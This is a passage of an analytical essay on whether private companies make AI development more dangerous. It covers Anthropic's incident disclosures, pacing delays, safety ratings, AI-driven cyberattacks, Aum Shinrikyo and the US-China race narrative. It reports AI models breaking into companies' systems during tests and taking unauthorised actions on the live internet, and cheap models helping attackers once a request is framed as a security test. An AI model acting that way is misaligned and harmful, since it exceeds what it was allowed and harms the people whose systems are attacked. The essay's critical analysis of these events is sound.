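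Anthropic published its incidents itself, which counts in its favour. It searched about 141,000 test transcripts, found three incidents and disclosed them on July 30. After discovering that the search had missed some transcripts, it found a fourth incident, widened the search to 481 million transcripts and published a second report. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In the second report it withdrew that assessment and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic also gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, eight weeks of wide access to its transcripts and staff, with an option to extend.

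Some observers suspect that such disclosures are partly advertising. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes one of the firm's analysts joking that Anthropic was boasting of three break-ins to outdo OpenAI. Advertising is a more plausible motive for the July report than for the second report, which made both the models and Anthropic's testing look worse.

A more serious weakness of self-reporting is that the public knows only about incidents that companies looked for, found and admitted. A company with no reported break-ins may not have looked for any. The number of reported incidents is therefore useless for ranking developers.

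### When caution costs money

Giving up sales is a bigger sacrifice for a company than publishing bad news. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a model called Mythos that could find unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The company withheld it from general release. In June it released a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, but the US Commerce Department ordered that model suspended within days on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute.

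Holding Mythos back must have cost Anthropic some revenue, and a company that cared only about the next quarter would probably have sold it. But releasing it could have been bad for business. If criminals had used Mythos to break into every browser, Anthropic's customers would have been among the victims, and people would have blamed Anthropic. Also, withholding a model from customers doesn't stop its developer from using it. The index's reviewers noted that OpenAI finished some of its outside testing only after broad use inside the company.

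Anthropic has since taken on much heavier obligations to investors and suppliers. It listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Fortune reported in November that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic can meet them comfortably only if its revenue keeps growing fast. A long pause would put that growth at risk while the payments were still due.

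Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security for the model's parameters and better alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. No incident had forced the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

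The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's delay will make very little difference to the danger. The delay applies to one training run, while Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the project's model, the later start postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

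Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. If the company kept to this throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

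In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because six weeks may be expensive for one company and still barely slow the field. The forecasts are also very uncertain, and they measure only days gained. Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly for security and alignment. If that work prevents the theft of a dangerous model, it could matter far more than three days gained. That will depend on what Anthropic achieves by January.

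Investors did not object, at least at first. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a year's pause. Investors may have decided, like the forecasters, that the delay would change almost nothing.

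### Why some developers do better than others

All of these companies need revenue, but they don't handle safety equally well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers in six areas. Overall scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table shows the July 2026 results, both overall and for three of the six areas.

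| Developer | Overall score | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | Preparation for existential risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
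| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The grades are expert opinions, based mainly on what the companies have published. The institute can't check whether a company does what its documents promise. Its evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their break-ins. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. A company that discloses little will score badly whatever it does in private. Several of the experts are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral objects that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

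Even so, it is hard to attribute the gap to scoring alone. Anthropic and xAI are both American companies that sell access to large models and compete for similar staff and chips. Anthropic has a detailed safety policy, an officer responsible for carrying it out and regular reports on the risks of its models. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If profit alone explained companies' safety practices, these two should be more alike. Anthropic's listing also suggests that a developer can lead the safety rankings and still attract a great deal of money.

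Wan and colleagues similarly argue that the wide spread in their transparency scores reflects how much each company cares about transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures. This inference seems hasty because, even if all companies want profit equally, what is profitable depends on a company's customers and market position. Wan and colleagues' own results for companies that sell to businesses suggest this. The differences between companies show that managers have real choices, but not that commercial pressure is weak.

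None of the nine companies in the safety index scored above a C+ overall. Changes over time are better evidence that the companies face a shared pressure. The four top-scoring companies differ in structure and in how much they disclose, yet all four weakened the same kind of promise.

Competition has also spread some good practices, an effect Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had done so. Laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on these policies.

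The practice of writing and publishing a safety policy, which costs little compared with a training run, spread in this way. The promise to stop work, which could have made a company fall behind its competitors, did not last. Competition for staff and reputation therefore seems able to raise safety standards when companies give up little to meet them, while rivalry weakens standards that require larger sacrifices. The standards that require larger sacrifices are probably the ones that matter most for preventing loss of control.

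### No state laboratory to compare with

The main limit of all this evidence is that it covers only companies. A test of whether private ownership makes AI development less safe would ideally compare these firms with a state-run laboratory that built equally capable models. No such laboratory is known to exist, and a covert one would not publish its accidents. Dropped promises and poor grades show that companies fall short of what the reviewers want, but not that a state-run laboratory facing the same competition would do better. The three Chinese developers in the index, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, cannot serve as the comparison because they are still companies, however close their ties to the state.

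The nearest thing to a comparison is an accident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and has no product to sell. In August 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers in this case had given the model internet access on purpose. So a public body had much the same kind of accident as the companies, with one of the same models. But the institute had only tested Mythos 5, which a private company had trained while racing its competitors.

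## How much of the danger comes from criminals and other private users?

Unlike the people involved in the accidents at the AI companies and the UK's testing institute, criminals intend harm, and they can use AI for it without building a model of their own. They can pay for access to a company's model, buy stolen access, or download an open-weight model and run it themselves. If the frontier developers were removed, these criminals would remain and would still have some of their tools.

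### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations protect their computers, reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Attackers had taken programs that security staff use to test their own networks, in which an AI agent carries out most of the tasks, and used them to attack other people's networks. The agency attributed the rise largely to the spread of these programs and to cheap models to run them with, either open-weight models or models accessed through illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

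The NCSC found that the agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect. Good basic security would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen.

The best-known of these programs is Artex, which a Chinese security engineer published in the summer of 2026. It can run on almost any large model. According to the FBI, Artex lets people with very little technical skill attack many targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The FBI and the NCSC can both be right, because plenty of hackers could already break into a neglected network, but now more people can, and each of them can try many more networks.

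Attacks can do much more damage just by becoming cheaper. Suppose that one small firm in a hundred has a serious security gap, and that a break-in is worth $20,000 to a thief. If checking each firm takes $1,000 of a skilled hacker's time, the thief spends $100,000 for every success and soon gives up. If an AI agent can check a firm for $10, each success costs $1,000, and small firms that thieves used to ignore become worth attacking.

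### How much of the rise was due to AI?

Reports of unauthorised access rose sharply in Japan in 2026. Companies there must tell the Personal Information Protection Commission, a government body, when they discover a leak of personal data. The commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, 303 in September (about 10 a day) and 830 in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of people using AI tools, but the commission's figures don't show how many.

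They also don't show how many attacks there were. When hackers break into a cloud provider, each of its customers may have to file a report. One attack in November, on the Japanese company Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). A few attacks of that size could account for the whole jump in October. Attacks on providers seem to have become more common, since a private survey found fewer than 10 cases a month until the summer and 52 in November. Companies also report a breach when they discover it, which may be long after it happened, and news of other breaches probably prompts more of them to look.

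Timing is the main reason to think AI played a large part. Artex came out in the summer, the NCSC dates its rise from September, and the Japanese reports jumped in October. Investigators have also linked Artex to attacks on Japanese financial institutions, but those attacks can't explain the 830 reports because the commission's count excludes financial and telecoms firms (Xinhua, *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April*, 2026). The exclusion also means the true total was higher.

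The British finding is about AI specifically, but the NCSC gave no number of attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that three weeks earlier, when the agency launched its annual review, officials had said that AI was exposing many more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on them. The two statements could both be true if many hackers were using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, because AI-assisted attacks would then have risen more than attacks overall. It seems safe to say that far more attackers were using AI by November, and that nobody has measured how much extra harm they did with it.

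It is also unclear how many of the attackers were private. The FBI did not identify anyone responsible in its broader warning on 5 December (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It had said in an earlier alert that both states and criminals were using Artex, and Microsoft has attributed one Artex attack on an American software company to hackers working for the Chinese state.

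States may be the larger problem for the most important targets. The head of the NCSC said in June 2026 that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's cyberattacks on Britain's critical infrastructure, which includes hospitals, power and water. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) and Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) differ on whether the agency handled its roughly 200 incidents in five months or twelve, but both give the same share for states. The share is presumably much lower for ordinary businesses, which interest foreign governments less but still attract thieves.

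### What a rich and determined cult could do

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried harder than any other private group to kill on a large scale with unconventional weapons. It began as a yoga studio in the 1980s and came to believe it should hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons.

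The cult also had scientists. The head of its biological work studied veterinary medicine and then virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult had better laboratories than his university, according to a 1995 US congressional report published by the Federation of American Scientists.

The fullest study of the programme is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The researchers interviewed leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who helped with the early research, summarises what the team learned about the biological weapons.

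Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed completely. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult repeatedly released what it hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts 10 failed attempts. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, including cult members who accidentally breathed the material in. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even with one, the cult would probably have failed at a later stage. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

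The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve agent, which it used to kill seven people in the town of Matsumoto in June 1994. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). An earlier attempt to assassinate a rival religious leader had failed and contaminated the attackers.

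Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, attributes the difference to the kind of skill involved. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Researchers call this hands-on feel tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and can't easily write down.

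Besides having more money, a state with the same aim could have bought materials through its own institutions, employed experienced specialists and worked without fear of the police. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria because an order might be traced. In 1990 it took apart its weapons facilities because it thought, wrongly, that the police were about to raid them. The police were in fact slow to investigate. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, officers took samples but tested them only after the attack on the underground.

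The one successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen also suggests that state resources matter. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the letters to a US bioweapons researcher who stole the anthrax from the laboratory where he worked. He acted as a private individual, but his training and material came from a government programme.

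These are very few cases, and Aum was an odd group that also wanted plasma guns and earthquake machines. Bleek warns that a more competent group might succeed where Aum failed. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up about 0.02% of all recorded terrorist attacks. By that estimate they are reassuringly rare, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how bad the worst one could be.

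### Can AI make up for missing skill?

People who worry about AI and terrorism argue that AI could supply what Aum lacked. Unless its developer has trained it to refuse, a capable model could give a small group expert advice at any time. The group would no longer have to recruit a specialist, who might grow suspicious, and could spot mistakes before wasting years on them.

The best evidence so far of danger from criminals and other private users comes from computer crime. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found people using AI at every stage of an attack. According to a summary of the findings by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, AI appears to have let low-skilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones. Anthropic chose accounts for which it had detailed evidence, so they are not a representative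 sample. It also sees only how its own models are used, and the most skilled attackers may avoid them to escape notice.

AI's benefit to the most skilled attackers is less clear. In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt models that anyone could buy or download. The FBI's December warning partly fits this forecast, since people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The evidence that AI has turned novices into competent hackers seems stronger than the evidence that it has made competent hackers rivals of a state. States are using AI too, so the gap between them and criminals may not shrink. A victim is still harmed by what the attacker can do, even if a government could do much more.

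Hacking is also the field where one would expect AI to help most, because the whole attack takes place in software and an agent can retry a failed step within seconds. Work in biology is slow and physical. Somebody has to obtain the materials, handle them safely and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and AI advice helps with only some of that. The autumn's attacks are therefore weak evidence of whether AI would help a group like Aum.

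How much AI would help a group like Aum depends partly on why Aum failed. Good advice might have corrected ignorance or carelessness, but it would have helped much less if the cult lacked practised skill or the right material. Bleek blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, so AI could help considerably, though the task would still be difficult. On Danzig's account, chemical weapons are the more immediate danger, because somebody with training can get further with written instructions for making them. But that person would still need materials and somewhere to work unnoticed, and after years of effort Aum killed 20 people in its two sarin attacks.

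### What would criminals lose if the frontier companies closed?

Criminals depend on models that other people have paid to train. No gang is likely to raise the billions of dollars a frontier developer spends on computers, so if those developers stopped, new abilities would reach criminals more slowly. States that carried on would have reasons to keep their models secret, and a criminal would have to steal one. The delay would matter most for abilities that no published model has yet. If some future model could guide an untrained person through the work that Aum failed at, keeping it out of public hands for even a few years could save many lives.

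Closing the companies would do much less to stop the attacks already under way. When the FBI examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled, it found that they mostly ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models were cheap and good enough, and they would assist with an attack if the user described it as a security test. An American ban would not apply to DeepSeek. A worldwide ban could close its paid service, but it would not stop people from running downloaded copies of open-weight models, because nobody can monitor those users or cut them off.

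Artex shows how little a developer can do to recall software after publishing it. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and modified versions kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a search that found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the withdrawal, though some of the panels found belonged to researchers and security testers. Artex is a program that directs AI models, not a model itself. Large open-weight models need more expensive hardware, which would slow their spread somewhat, but their developers have no better way to recall them.

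Companies that keep their models on their own computers can at least ban people, as Anthropic did, but this protection is imperfect because access can be stolen. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal customers' access to AI models, then using that access to run agents that stole more. Closing the companies would cut off this access, but it would also end the monitoring that catches some of the thieves.

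Removing private developers would also take away models that defenders could use to find security flaws. The British government tested frontier AI on its own networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. Old open-weight models should become less useful for hacking as organisations repair the flaws those models can find, but the repairs will take longer if defenders have no better models of their own. A state that took over frontier development could share its models with hospitals and power companies, though it might prefer to keep the flaws secret for its own spies to use. The human body can't be patched like software, so a published model that could help make a biological weapon would stay dangerous for much longer.

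A ban on publishing the weights of models above some level of danger would deal with that risk more directly than closing the companies. The ban would have to be in place before the weights are published and bind Chinese developers as well as American ones.

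## Did companies create the race between the United States and China?

Many Americans fear that a rule binding their own developers but not DeepSeek would give China the lead in AI. This is the usual argument in Washington against slowing down. Some researchers think American companies created this fear, or at least encouraged it, because it helps them win contracts and defeat regulation. If the race depends on companies promoting this fear, it might fade without them, but it would continue if governments have their own reasons for wanting it.

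### What the companies told Washington

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, sets out the case against the companies. Liu summarises it in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The four researchers trace the idea of a race with China from 2017 to 2025 through testimony, advertisements, essays and policy papers, and ask what the people who spread it wanted from the government.

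In one of the earliest episodes, in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", named after the programme that built the first atomic bombs, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim about China was just a sales pitch.

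The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, argued against regulation by warning the Senate that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. The Senate was questioning him after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to win favor with the Chinese government.

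Companies that sell to the military had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Palantir's chief executive gave similar warnings, and his company won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor later vetoed the bill.

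The clearest example is a document OpenAI (2025) sent the White House in March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. It mentions China more than 30 times, mostly as "the PRC" or "the CCP", and links every request to China. OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, which it said were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. It also asked for faster permits for data centres and power lines, and for the government to buy more AI. On copyright, it argued that Chinese developers would train on everything anyway, and if American companies couldn't do the same, "the race for AI is effectively over".

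In a second submission, in October, OpenAI applied the argument to electricity. It said China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, so America needed to build more. The comparison is fair enough, and a company can profit from a true warning. But companies use the same warning to support different policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling chips to China so that America stays ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such limits "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

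The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it brings them the patronage of the US government and perhaps of other governments.

Liu and Hashim, one of the study's authors, have some conflicts of interest that readers should know about. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funds the centre that employs Liu as a resident journalist. It funded two of the think tanks that shaped American policy on China and AI, paid for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Liu's summary discloses all of this, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

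The study shows that companies repeated the idea and often gained from it, but the larger problem is that it doesn't show whether officials would have believed the idea anyway. Samm Sacks, a China specialist whom Liu interviewed, called it an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. If she is right, the companies were appealing to a fear officials already had.

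### What the governments did

In 2017 China's State Council published its *New Generation AI Development Plan*, which set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed at once. A rival government's plan to lead in a technology with military uses would probably have worried the Pentagon even without prompting from companies such as Facebook.

Congress then created the National Security Commission on AI, which reported in 2021 that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment, and closer work between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the technology industry. Its report is therefore weak evidence that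 the state reached its view independently of the industry.

The chip controls of October 2022 are better evidence. A month before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration cut China off from advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Some of America's largest technology companies stood to lose sales, and an industry group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has since opposed stronger controls. A government that only did what companies asked would not have chosen this policy, although Anthropic later became one of its strongest supporters.

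Part of the thinking behind the controls came from people working on AI alignment, rather than from companies or officials. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces the idea of computing power as a strategic "chokepoint" to them, and indirectly to early papers by Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model with the competing teams. Several officials who worked on the controls had passed through the same few think tanks and government offices, and one had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Some of the people most worried about a reckless race therefore helped persuade the US government that it had to win the race.

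By the end of Biden's term, the idea was driving policy. Axios reported in January 2025 that senior officials privately judged every move by whether it would keep China from reaching AGI first. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, similar to the one Altman had attributed to China seven years earlier.

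The Trump administration continued to treat AI development as a race but changed what winning meant. Several of its officials doubt that AGI is close, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for reducing regulations, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and using AI more in government.

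That list looks a lot like OpenAI's. But OpenAI's submission begins by quoting an order Trump had signed in January that made "global dominance" in AI US policy. On this point at least, the company was tailoring its requests to an aim the president had already announced. The industry may also have influenced policy earlier, through the president's advisers. Sacks had invested in AI companies, and two other senior advisers had worked for Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI.

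Members of Congress took up the idea too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and finds that both company witnesses and senators expressed "AI nationalism", its term for the belief that American companies serve the country's values and interests by building AI. After years of this, it is hard to tell who is persuading whom, and the most one can say is that companies strengthened and steered a rivalry that governments had their own reasons to pursue.

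### Is China trying to build AGI?

A country can want to lead in AI without trying to be the first to build AGI. It might instead aim to put AI in every factory and hospital, where cheap, reliable models matter more than the most capable one. The danger of losing control of AI comes mainly from the push toward AGI and superintelligence, so what China is trying to build matters as much as how strongly it wants to lead.

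Most of the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government has a different goal from Silicon Valley's. China's AI+ initiative, which Liu describes as the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, aims to spread AI through the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed whole economies over decades without any country winning because it invented them first.

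The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one programme, as far as outsiders can tell. A state would almost certainly have to do so to build AGI quickly by Silicon Valley's method of training ever larger models on ever more chips.

Chinese developers have stated more ambitious goals than those in their government's documents. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI, but they have spent much less on it than American companies. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Liu wrote, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, believes that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

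Some writers conclude there is no race between the countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the American story of a race with China largely a fiction and says the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument.

There is serious evidence on the other side. China still aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its guidance funds invest state money toward that goal. *The three main doctrines* itself cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns. Governments don't usually guard experts that closely if they see the technology as similar to electrification. By October 2025, NBC News was reporting that China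 had started to talk about superintelligence.

Some analysts think both countries are racing, whatever their documents say. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, written for the Austrian research institute oiip and Austria's defence ministry, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two powers. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and finds little sign of an agreement to restrain the second.

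The absence of a big Chinese push may also be due more to a shortage of chips than to a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital, to bet everything on ever larger models. If that is the reason, more chips could change the strategy. The United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and China is trying to make its own.

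China's public plans are therefore good evidence that its government has not made AGI a national goal. They are much weaker evidence that it would stay out of a race if it had the means to compete or thought it was about to lose, and they are no evidence about a covert programme. The plans also don't remove the pressure on American developers. Späth notes that openly published models have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months. A Californian company with a Chinese model a few months behind its own will feel pressure to hurry whether or not Beijing is aiming for AGI.

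### Would a country gain by racing?

The possibility that the other side will race doesn't by itself show that racing is wise. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They grant, among other things, that AGI may come soon and that whoever controls it might dominate everyone else.

They argue, in part, that speed makes safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous. A test helps only if the developer can stop when the result is bad, which a country determined to be first can't do. Researchers also have less time to learn from each model. If racing doubles the pace, they have half as long to study a model and use it for safety work before a more capable one replaces it.

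Better technical methods would leave other dangers in place. A government with a perfectly obedient AGI could use it for conquest, and a rival that saw this coming might attack first. Preventing either takes treaties and trust, which people can't build faster just because AI has improved.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning the race would bring lasting dominance. A small lead may not be enough against a nuclear-armed rival, and a large one is hard to keep because spies can steal a model's parameters and competitors can copy its abilities by training on its answers. A country falling far behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

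They summarise this with a simple game between two countries. The table gives one country's payoff at each stage of the argument. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
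| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. In the last row, a country does better by holding back if its rival also holds back (5 against 3), but by racing if its rival races (1 against 0). With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same.

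In the third row, a country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. The dangers of a race and the doubtful prize are therefore not enough to make restraint the better choice in this game without the gains from cooperation. To get those gains, governments would need ways to check on each other and punish cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for how to punish it.

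They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic because each country's behaviour affects the other's. But they note that if a joint race might end in human extinction, it could be worse than letting the rival win, in which case a country should hold back whatever the rival does. Much of the disagreement between people who fear China and people who fear AI is about whether a joint race or a rival's victory would be worse.

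The two philosophers wrote a second paper with Matthew Rendall, who works on international relations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a country that races may lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. Part of the risk of war comes from misjudgement. Because nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, two governments might each believe they were ahead and enter a crisis expecting to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two powers could already end up fighting.

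Rendall and his co-authors also answer the best-known argument for racing, made by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wanted the United States to build a large enough lead that it could give up part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. The three reply that this plan assumes China would not respond as the United States pulled ahead, and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the current government wants to do so.

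They conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if Washington keeps saying there is a race. They cite the loosened chip controls and the lack of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons as signs that a full race hasn't begun. They recommend that the United States work on safety alone and with China, and share what it learns, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI.

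Both papers rely heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh for their account of China, so they don't add much independent support to the view that Beijing isn't racing. Their argument that a race would be dangerous doesn't depend on that view, and it becomes more urgent if the view is wrong.

### If the companies stopped asking for a race

Something close to a test came in September 2026. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, which Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins," and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he and his allies dismissed the companies'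 concerns as overblown or self-serving. People had said much the same about the companies' warnings on China.

The industry was divided, so this isn't a clean test. A month earlier, Zuckerberg had publicly urged "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and investors who oppose regulation still had allies in the White House. Trump may have been siding with one group of companies against another. Still, the heads of two of the three leading American laboratories had asked for a slower pace, and Trump refused, citing the rivalry with China that OpenAI had spent years promoting.

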